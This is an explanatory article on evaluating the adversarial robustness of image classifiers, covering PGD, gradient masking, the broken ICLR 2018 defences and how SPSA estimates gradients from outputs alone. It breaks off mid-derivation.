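# Gradient-free attacks such as SPSA as tests of whether a defence is genuinely robust

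## What a robustness test measures, and why a failed attack proves little

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives the standard illustration, in which a perturbation too faint for a person to notice caused GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the period, to change its label for a photograph to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, repeats the example.

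Many research groups have since proposed defences, which alter a model's training, architecture or input handling to stop such attacks. To test a defence, an evaluator attacks the defended model and counts the inputs it still classifies correctly. Most tests use attacks that follow the model's own gradients, the derivatives that show which way to change each pixel. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) added attacks that need no gradients from the model, mainly simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which estimates a gradient from pairs of output values. They suspected that some defences scored well because the usual attacks could not find the adversarial examples, not because few existed.

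Random noise would make an easier but much weaker test. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to running and judging robustness tests. Someone who searches for failures on purpose has a far better chance.

### What the attacker may do

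A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The attacker's goal may be to cause any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong label (a targeted attack). For a malware detector, perhaps the only error that matters is classifying a malicious program as benign.

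The main limit on the attacker is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make. For images it usually caps the change to any single pixel value. This is a bound on the ℓ∞ norm, $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel value of 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 may end anywhere between 92 and 108, and the attacker may change every pixel value in the image at once. Uesato and colleagues write their budgets on the 0–255 scale, as ε = 8 or ε = 2.

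The budget is small so that the correct label stays the same throughout the allowed region, but it only roughly matches what people can see. A one-pixel shift of the whole picture is invisible, yet it can change pixel values along the edges of objects by far more than 8 and so fall outside the budget. Carlini and colleagues defend the convention on the narrower ground that a model that fails inside the allowed region will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too, although success inside it implies nothing about them.

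### An attack as an optimisation problem

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. Write $z_j(x)$ for the score of class $j$ on input $x$, and $y$ for the correct class. The margin loss is

$$J(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x),$$

the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If a picture of a cat scores 7.1 for "cat" and 5.3 for "dog", its nearest rival, the margin is 1.8. A perturbation that brings the two scores to 6.0 and 6.4 makes the margin −0.4, and the model now predicts "dog". The attacker therefore has a constrained minimisation to solve: make $J(x)$ as small as possible while $x$ stays within ε of the original image $x_0$. Any negative value is a success.

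Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to attempt this. In the version that uses only the signs of the gradient, one step is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for every pixel value, the rate at which the margin grows as that value rises. Each value then moves by a fixed amount α in the direction that lowers the margin. The projection Π brings any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value, and in practice the attacker also keeps each value within the valid pixel range. With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 and always moves upwards reaches 108 after four steps and stays there.

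The sign in front of α causes confusion. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use a plus because they maximise the training loss. Uesato and colleagues minimise the margin, so their step needs a minus. Their PGD formula wrongly has a plus, but their SPSA pseudocode correctly has a minus. Uesato and colleagues also replace the plain step with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate, and start from a random point inside the budget.

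PGD is not guaranteed to find the minimum, because the loss surface of a neural network has many local optima. The choice of loss can also mislead the search. Many attacks maximise the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for the correct class. Suppose that at one point in the allowed region a three-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and each of the others 0.30. The prediction is right and the cross-entropy is 0.92. At a second point, the correct class has 0.45 and one rival has 0.55. The prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would return the first point and miss the success at the second. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that such attacks maximise an upper bound on the classification error, and that raising the bound need not raise the error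 itself.

The margin loss has the right sign at both points, but it can also be the wrong objective. Some defences add dummy classes, which are extra outputs that a perturbed input can be assigned to without harming the defender. An attack that only raises the highest rival score pushes the input into a dummy class and stops. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) attributes severe overestimates of these defences' robustness to this mismatch.

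### True risk, measured risk and the gap between them

Uesato and colleagues start from the quantity that an evaluator would like to know. For a model $m_\theta$ with parameters θ, and inputs $x$ with labels $y$ from a data distribution $D$, the true adversarial risk is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{x' \in N_\varepsilon(x)} \ell(m_\theta(x'), y)\Big].$$

Here $N_\varepsilon(x)$ is the allowed region around $x$, and $\ell$ is the loss. $L$ is the worst loss in the region around each input, averaged over inputs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, $L$ is the share of inputs for which the model mislabels at least one point in the region.

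The trouble is the inner supremum. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that exact robust accuracy is NP-hard to compute even for networks with a single layer, so exact methods do not scale to the models that people want to test. A test therefore puts a particular attack $f$ in place of the supremum, and measures

$$\hat{L}(\theta, f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(m_\theta(f(\theta, x, y)), y)\big],$$

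the average loss at the points that $f$ returns. Robust accuracy, the figure in most papers, is $1 - \hat{L}$ under the 0–1 loss. In common usage it means accuracy under PGD with a fixed number of steps or a fixed step size, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that such evaluations are particularly sensitive to the attack's settings. A robust accuracy without the name and settings of the attack is an incomplete number.

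Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the two risks the model's obscurity to the attack:

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f).$$

Obscurity, the average gap between the worst loss in the allowed region and the loss the attack finds, is never negative. The attack returns one point from the region, and the loss at that point cannot exceed the worst loss. This holds for every input, so it holds for the average. Ordinary test accuracy can be too high or too low, and using more test images shrinks that error but does not reduce obscurity.

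Suppose a model correctly classifies 1,000 unperturbed images. PGD finds adversarial examples for 300 of them, and the paper reports a robust accuracy of 70%. A second attack, under the same budget, then finds adversarial examples for 600. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 40%, and the reported figure was at least 30 points too high. In the notation above, the measured risk under PGD is 0.30, the true risk is at least 0.60, and the obscurity to PGD is at least 0.30. The true accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 40%. If 50 of the images that PGD broke are not among the second attack's 600, then 650 images have a known adversarial example and the upper bound drops to 35%. Counting image by image across all attacks, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, can therefore give a tighter bound.

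Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Returning every image unchanged gives a valid upper bound, the model's ordinary accuracy, but that bound is useless for measuring robustness. A formal certificate gives a lower bound by proving, for given inputs, that no perturbation within the budget changes the label, though this bound is often far below the true robust accuracy.

The gap is often large in practice. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. With a version that used slightly more computation, they found lower robust accuracy than published in all cases but one, and the drop was more than 10% for 13 models.

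AutoAttack's figures are also upper bounds on robust accuracy. The defence Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which classifies an image from several noisy copies at different resolutions, kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced that to 54.0% with 500 steps of ordinary PGD. Accuracy fell to 27.5% when they crafted the perturbations on a version of the model with a simpler rule for combining its internal predictions, and averaged gradients over the defence's randomness. More steps, more averaging and a different loss reduced it to 11.3%. All the attacks used a perturbation budget of 8/255. These results are averages over repeated runs on only 100 images, but sampling error does not explain a fall of 50 points.

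The same report shows how an upper bound can be wrong. In its first version, a bug made each stage of the attack measure the budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the perturbations grew to ten times the limit. Examples that exceed the budget don't count against the defence. For their corrected PGD attack, the team saved the final images to disk and evaluated them with a separate script, which is an easy precaution for anyone who runs such a test.

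A failed attack is some evidence of robustness, but how much depends on why we think the attack would have found an adversarial example if one existed. Mądry and colleagues tried to provide such reasons for PGD. For five images from each of two datasets, they restarted it from 100,000 random points in the allowed region, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture doesn't cover attacks that work without gradients, and they conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

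Some authors now warn that stronger attacks may reduce the figures they report. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) gives this warning and reports that its defence has 76.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD and 81.81% under Square Attack, which uses only output scores. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the higher one adds nothing to the lower.

### What each kind of attacker can see

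The last part of a threat model is the attacker's knowledge. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks by the information they use, and the benchmark *BlackboxBench* (2023) keeps the same division for attacks without access to the model's internals.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The whole model, including parameters and gradients | PGD |
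| Score-based | The output scores for any input the attacker submits | SPSA, Square Attack |
| Hard-label | The predicted class only | Boundary Attack |
| Transfer | A substitute model, but not the inside of the target | PGD on the substitute |

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original along the edge of the misclassified region. It needs many more queries than attacks that use the model's scores. A transfer attack builds its inputs on a substitute model without querying the target, but its success depends on how similar the two models are. Uesato and colleagues warn that an input can fool the substitute perfectly and leave the target unaffected.

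A defence should normally be tested against a white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues justify this by Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that a system must remain secure even when the adversary knows how it works. Robustness to an attacker who knows everything implies robustness to one who knows less, but not the reverse.

An evaluator with full access to a model can still choose an attack that ignores its gradients, because the threat model limits what the attacker may know but doesn't require the attacker to use all of it. A gradient describes the loss only in an infinitesimally small neighbourhood of the current point. If a defence makes the loss flat, jagged or random at that scale (gradient masking), PGD has no useful direction to follow, even when adversarial examples exist elsewhere in the allowed region. A score-based attack instead measures how the output changes when the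 input moves a finite distance, and it runs through the complete defended model, including any non-differentiable steps.

On a model with informative gradients, a gradient-free attack should find fewer adversarial examples than PGD. When it finds more, Carlini and colleagues treat the result as strong evidence of gradient masking. Each new adversarial example within the budget lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy, whichever attack found it, so the evaluator can use the result before settling the cause.

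## Recognising a defence that may be masking its gradients

An evaluator can often suspect gradient masking before running SPSA or any other gradient-free attack, because some defence designs make it likely and certain patterns in the results of ordinary attacks suggest it.

### How the idea developed

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues gave the name "gradient masking" to defences that leave an attacker without a usable gradient. They argued that a model defended this way often remains vulnerable to the adversarial examples that affect a smooth version of it. An attacker can train a substitute model to approximate that smooth version, and then run a transfer attack.

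They tried this on adversarially trained models, which learn to classify adversarial examples correctly. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a model trained on perturbations of size 0.15 misclassified up to 71.25% of the substitute's images. The attack failed on a model trained on perturbations of size 0.3. They concluded that training on small perturbations had only masked the gradient, whereas training on larger ones prevented the attack.

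The larger size did not settle the matter. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, trained a model with perturbations of size 0.3 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full budget,

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x)),$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss. The model misclassified 3.6% of the FGSM images that they crafted on the model itself, but 18.2% of those that they crafted on a different network. An attacker with full knowledge of the target thus did worse than one who had never seen it. In their account, masking leaves the model's decision boundary mostly where it was and damages only the gradient that points towards it.

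Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then distinguished two causes of the problem. A model may learn to break gradient descent during training, as Tramèr's did, or the designer may build a defence that necessarily breaks it. The paper introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for the second case and identified three kinds.

### Three ways a design can spoil the gradient

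Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000, with a one for every tenth that it exceeds. All values from 0.61 to 0.69 produce the same code, so the derivative there is zero. At 0.70 the code jumps and has no derivative. An attacker can still change the code with small perturbations. With ten levels and evenly spread pixel values, a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) can push roughly six values in ten across a threshold.

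Ordinary PGD could not run on thermometer encoding, so its designers built a special attack that searches over the codes. Under that attack, they reported CIFAR-10 accuracy of 50% for the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training. Images crafted on a separate, adversarially trained model reduced the 80% to 67%. This should have raised doubts, because a transfer attack had beaten the white-box one. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's steps with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and to 30% with adversarial training. Adversarial training without any encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the combined model having trained only against the weak special attack.

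Stochastic gradients arise when a defence makes random choices at test time. One ImageNet defence rescales each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and pads it with zeros, at random positions, to 331 pixels. That allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position. The attacker cannot predict which combination the defence will use next, and a gradient computed for one may point the wrong way for another. The defence's designers attacked a small, fixed set of combinations, and accuracy on images the model had originally classified correctly fell to 32.8%. Their attack had overfit to that set, but they dismissed an attack over many more combinations as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over fresh random draws at every step (expectation over transformation). Accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if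 the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very deep computations, typically a loop that runs before the classifier. Defense-GAN, for example, uses a generative network trained to produce realistic images. The defence searches by gradient descent for the generated image closest to the input, and classifies that image instead. An attacker who wants the gradient of the whole process has to differentiate through every step of the search, and each step multiplies the gradient by another factor. Over 100 steps, shrinking the gradient by a tenth each time leaves about 0.003% of it, while enlarging it by a tenth each time makes it nearly 14,000 times larger. Athalye and colleagues showed that the generator can itself produce adversarial examples, which a perfect search would return unchanged. The real search is imperfect and alters them, so the best attack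 on the full defence succeeded on only 45% of images.

### The ICLR 2018 defences

These examples come from a survey by Athalye and colleagues of the nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) with claims of white-box robustness but no formal proof. They judged that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, under the threat model set out in each paper.

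| Defence | Kind of obfuscation | Data | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
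| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the data sets, budgets and distance measures differ. Several of the papers also proposed combining their method with adversarial training, but the table gives the accuracy of each method alone. Accuracy still fell by a large amount. The strongest input transformations, such as rebuilding an image from patches of clean ones, had kept more than 60% accuracy in their designers' tests.

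Local intrinsic dimensionality fits the pattern less well than the others. It is a measure for detecting adversarial examples, and its designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defence. The successful attack on it crafted high-confidence adversarial examples on the unprotected classifier, without taking the detector into account. This shows that the detector fails, but it is weak evidence that the detector had looked strong because of masked gradients.

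The two defences that survived had both been tested with strong iterative attacks in their original papers, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce accuracy below what either paper reported. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, had been tested with a single gradient step. An attack with ten random draws per step and a fix for division by numbers close to zero reduced its accuracy to 0%.

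### Masking that nobody designed

A designer can avoid every non-differentiable operation, random choice and long loop and still end up with useless gradients.

Single-step adversarial training is the best-known way for a defence to end up masking its gradients. During training, FGSM generates perturbed images and the model learns to classify them correctly. It can do so by becoming robust, or by changing its gradient so that FGSM produces harmless images. Tramèr and colleagues found signs of the latter. An undefended network misclassified 24.7% of the images that FGSM crafted on their adversarially trained MNIST model, compared with 62.4% of those crafted on another undefended network. When they replaced the input entirely with the signed gradient, the adversarially trained model still predicted the right digit 43% of the time, because the gradient often traced the digit's outline.

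They also plotted the loss around a single image. Very close to the image, the loss rose steeply along the model's own gradient. Further out in the same direction it hardly changed, while following the gradient of a different model led to an adversarial example. The loss surface curved so sharply near the image that the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss a full step away.

Their remedy for the attacker was to leave the curved region before measuring the slope. RAND+FGSM first takes a random step of size α and spends the rest of the budget on a gradient step:

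$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\mathcal{N}(0, I)), \qquad x_{adv} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} \ell(x')).$$

Switching from FGSM to RAND+FGSM raised the error rate from 3.6% to 34.1% on the MNIST model and from 26.8% to 64.3% on an adversarially trained ImageNet model. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that this points to masking because RAND+FGSM uses part of its budget on a random guess, which should not find a better direction than the true gradient. But RAND+FGSM also beat FGSM by about 2 to 10 percentage points on every undefended model that Tramèr and colleagues tried, so a small advantage is weak evidence of masking.

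*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) uses the same comparison to prevent gradient masking. When a model begins to mask its gradients, its scores for the FGSM and RAND+FGSM versions of an image diverge. The method adds the squared distance between the two sets of scores to the training loss, which penalises masking as it begins. Simply training on RAND+FGSM images did not improve robustness much.

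Ordinary arithmetic can also mask gradients. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. They trained six models without any defence: a linear support vector machine, three convolutional networks (the small SimpleCNN, VGG-16 and ResNet-20) and two vision transformers (CaiT and Twins). They then ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031 on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles. For the ResNet-20 trained on clear-cut bubbles, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 images. For SimpleCNN, it was zero for all 500 marked bubbles and none of the blank ones. The support vector machine never produced a zero gradient on these images.

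The zero gradient comes from the last layer, where a softmax turns the scores $z$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the scores is $p - y$, where $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. For one image, ResNet-20 gave the two classes scores of 49.218 and −48.582. The probability of the wrong class is then about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, far below the smallest number that the 32-bit format holds at full precision (about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸), and the computation returned zero. The computed probabilities were therefore exactly 1 and 0, which made $p - y$ zero. Backpropagation multiplies by $p - y$, so the derivative for every pixel was zero too. A very similar image had scores of 18.516 and −18.059, and its gradient was not zero. PGD uses only the sign of each derivative, so a gradient of 10⁻¹⁶ moves a pixel as far as a gradient of 1 does,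 but an exact zero doesn't move it at all.

Mahmood and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy with the difference between the two class scores, which is the two-class form of the margin loss from the previous section. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack uses the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, which divides the margin by a second difference that involves the third-highest score. A two-class model has no third score, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator. Its derivative is 1 with respect to one score and −1 with respect to the other, however confident the model is.

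They compared the two losses with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. For the ResNet-20 trained on a larger set that included ambiguous marks, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack was 16.8% at a budget of 4/255 and 64.7% at 16/255. With the score difference, it was 0% at both. The ResNet-20 trained on clear-cut bubbles kept 100% accuracy under cross-entropy at every budget, up to the full pixel range. The score difference lowered its accuracy to 0% at the full range, but only to 99.5% at 16/255 and not at all at 8/255. Zero gradients therefore prove only that the attack did not search for adversarial examples, and the model may have none within a small budget.

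Starting PGD from a random point does not reliably fix the problem, because the gradient can be zero there too. Mahmood and colleagues did not test 64-bit arithmetic, which would extend the range.

They believe they were the first to observe masking in classifiers without a defence. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, had already reported something close to it in models trained for privacy. Differentially private training limits how much a model reveals about any one training example by capping each example's gradient and adding noise. When one of their two network designs was trained on MNIST with high noise and a high cap, the success rate of PGD levelled off below 100% after about ten steps, even with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The other design showed no plateau. Tursynbek and colleagues had earlier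 taken results like the first design's to mean that private training also improved robustness.

### The published warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five behaviours that suggest masked or obfuscated gradients. Each involves two attacks, or two settings of the same attack, one of which should do at least as well as the other.

- Single-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack with sensible settings can do everything a single step does and then improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck in a local optimum.
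- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. The gradient must then be leading the white-box attack astray, as in the transfer result for thermometer encoding, 67% accuracy against 80%.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget do not reach 100% success. If the attacker may change every pixel to any value, a picture of a cat can become a picture of a dog. The ballot classifier that kept 100% accuracy at the full pixel range showed beyond doubt that the attack was broken.
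- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. A hit means that adversarial examples are common enough to find by chance, and the gradient search still failed to reach them.
- A larger budget does not increase success. Every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. For the VGG-16 ballot model trained on the larger set, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack was 0% at 64/255 and 45.3% at 255/255.

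Boenisch and colleagues use a longer version with seven items, stated as properties of healthy gradients. It adds that more iterations should increase an attack's success and that white-box attacks should outperform attacks transferred from a similar substitute model. It also lists the comparison with gradient-free attacks as a separate item.

A warning sign of gradient masking shows that an attack has failed to optimise its objective, and poor attack settings can cause that as easily as a defence can. For example, an iterative attack will do worse than FGSM on an ordinary model if its steps are too small to cross the allowed region. The evaluator should therefore tune the attack before concluding that the defence masks its gradients.

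The absence of warning signs is harder to interpret, because the signs detect inconsistency between attacks. A defence that weakens all of the attacks to a similar degree can pass every check even though all its accuracy figures are too high. The ballot study contains a mild case. Under the cross-entropy attack, the Twins transformer trained on the larger set kept 24.3% accuracy at 4/255 and 0% at every larger budget, which satisfies the items on budgets. Attacking the score difference instead reduced the 24.3% to 1.1%.

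### A defence that passes every check

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five behaviours may not describe every case of masking, but many later papers used them as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight such papers and offers a counterexample.

Their example is Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside the network every time it runs. In the default version, each weight $v$ becomes $v + \alpha\eta$, where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with the same spread as the weights in that layer, and $\alpha$ is a scale that the network learns during adversarial training. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and a transformer, DeiT-S, on all 1,000, each with and without the noise. They then attacked the networks using ten steps of PGD with five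 restarts, first in its ordinary form and then with each gradient averaged over 25 draws of the noise for ResNet-50 and 5 for DeiT-S.

| Model and budget | No noise, ordinary PGD | Noise, ordinary PGD | Noise, PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

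The table shows the version with one noise scale per layer. Under ordinary PGD, the noise appears to help in every row. For ResNet-50 at 4/255, it appears to add almost 10 points, but under PGD with averaged gradients the noisy model is more than 6 points worse than the one without noise. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model, budget and noise placement, and in all of them the noisy model did worse than the noise-free one under averaged PGD.

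Such a defence probably passes the checks because the noise blurs the gradient without destroying it. Each measured gradient is the average gradient plus a random error, and some of the error cancels over ten steps. PGD still beats FGSM, a larger budget still helps, and random sampling still finds few adversarial examples. The attacks rank in the expected order, but each is weaker than it should be.

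The counterexample has a weakness. Popovic and colleagues did not run the five checks on their own ImageNet models, but relied on the paper that introduced the noise method, which reported none of the five signs. The checks also depend on the strength of the attacks used. Finding that black-box attacks do not beat white-box attacks means little if the black-box attack was weak, and a stronger one might have exposed the noise. The main conclusion still holds, because the original paper reported a clean result on the checks and was wrong about the source of the robustness. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding attacks with averaged gradients to the list, and caution that even this may not catch every case.

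Researchers still treat the list as a test to pass. Zhang, Hu and Min (2025), in *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, propose a training method for spiking networks, whose units communicate through all-or-nothing pulses. They list the five signs in a table, tick each one, and report that their method "passes all checks". Some of the ticks are well supported. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained model kept 74.43% accuracy under FGSM and 44.38% under seven steps of PGD, which is the expected order, and its accuracy levelled off as they added more steps. The tick for random sampling has much weaker support. Zhang, Hu and Min argue that gradient attacks have not failed, because FGSM and PGD both find adversarial examples. That is a reasonable argument, but it does not replace a random search, which might still succeed on images where gradient attacks fail.

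Spiking networks need more care because a unit that either fires or does not has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Training and white-box attacks therefore both rely on a surrogate gradient, a smooth function that stands in for the true derivative. The choice of approximation can greatly change how robust a model appears. In *MPD-SGR*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attacked one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with the Carlini–Wagner attack, an optimisation method that works on the model's output scores, using two ways of approximating the gradient. Accuracy was 34.38% with one and 65.05% with the other.

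Jiang and colleagues' defence acts on the surrogate gradient, which is non-zero only while a unit's internal voltage is close to its firing threshold. Their training penalty reduces the share of voltages in that range. This may make the network less sensitive to small changes, as they intend, but it also shrinks the gradient that a white-box attacker follows. They report that transfer attacks did less damage than white-box ones and take this as a sign that the robustness does not come from obfuscation, with a longer analysis in an appendix. But they crafted the transfer images on a substitute network trained without the penalty, so the attack may have been weak because the two networks differed.

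## How SPSA estimates a gradient from outputs alone

A white-box attack on a spiking network depends on the choice of surrogate gradient. An evaluator can avoid that choice by measuring slopes directly, which means moving the input a little, running the complete defended model again, and recording how much the loss changes.

The simplest way to do this takes one input value at a time. Let $D$ be the number of values in the input, and let $e_i$ be the vector with a one in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The derivative of the loss $J$ with respect to value $i$ is approximately

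$$\frac{J(x + \delta e_i) - J(x - \delta e_i)}{2\delta}.$$

Here δ (delta) is the probe size, the distance the input value moves for each measurement. Each derivative requires two evaluations of the model, so the whole gradient requires $2D$. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so $D$ is 3,072 and the gradient takes 6,144 evaluations. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, $D$ is 150,528, and a single step of the attack takes more than 300,000 evaluations.

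This is practical on small images. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues ran PGD-style attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with gradients measured this way, and succeeded about as often as white-box attacks. On larger images, they would have needed an estimate that took fewer queries.

### Two evaluations instead of 2D

James Spall introduced SPSA in *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (1992). He had in mind engineering problems where every measurement of the loss takes time or money. His *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (1998) gives the example of locating buried objects from electrical measurements at the surface. SPSA took about four minutes on a PC of the time, whereas changing one variable at a time would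 have taken six to seven hours.

The method moves all the values at once, in a random direction $v$, and uses the same two measurements for every coordinate:

$$\hat g_i(x) = \frac{J(x + \delta v) - J(x - \delta v)}{2\delta\, v_i}.$$

In the usual version, each $v_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Dividing by $v_i$ is then the same as multiplying by it, so the gradient estimate is the measured slope times $v$. Every coordinate gets an estimate of the same size, whether or not it affected the loss. A single estimate is therefore mostly wrong, but the errors cancel when we average over many directions.

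To see the cancellation, suppose the loss is linear with gradient (3, −1, 2). Its slope along $v$ is then the dot product of $v$ with the gradient.

| Direction $v$ | Measured slope | Estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 − 1 + 2 = 4 | (4, 4, 4) | 30 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 14 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 | (6, −6, 6) | 50 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | −3 − 1 + 2 = −2 | (2, −2, −2) | 18 |
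| Average | | (3, −1, 2) | 28 |

None of the four estimates is close to the gradient, and one is zero, but their average equals the gradient. The other four possible directions are the negatives of the four used here, and they give the same estimates because reversing $v$ changes the sign of both the slope and the vector it multiplies.

Spall's theory allows other random directions if the components are independent, symmetric about zero and have finite inverse moments, meaning that the average of $1/|v_i|$ must be finite. Gaussian components fail the last condition because values near zero are too common. Components between 0.01 and 0.001 in size add about 1.8 to the average of $1/|v_i|$, and each further tenfold reduction in size adds another 1.8, so the average is infinite. In practice, a component of 0.001 would multiply the measured slope by 1,000 and outweigh every other estimate. A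 uniform distribution around zero fails for the same reason, though Spall mentions a robot-control application that used one with the values near zero removed.

The ±1 distribution is the best of the permitted distributions in the long run, a result Spall credits to Sadegh and Spall's *Optimal Random Perturbations for Stochastic Approximation using a Simultaneous Perturbation Gradient Approximation*. Cao cautions in *Non-Bernoulli Perturbation Distributions for Small Samples in Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation* (2014) that this may not hold for short runs.

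### Why the estimate is right on average

Real losses are curved, so the argument needs a Taylor expansion. Write $g$ for the true gradient and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives at $x$. Then

$$J(x \pm \delta v) = J(x) \pm \delta\, g^\top v + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2\, v^\top H v \pm O(\delta^3).$$

Subtracting one measurement from the other removes $J(x)$ and the whole second-derivative term, because both have the same sign in the two expansions. Dividing by 2δ leaves $g^\top v$ plus an error of order δ². Multiplying by $v_i$, and using $v_i^2 = 1$, gives

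$$\hat g_i = g_i + \sum_{j \neq i} g_j v_j v_i + O(\delta^2).$$

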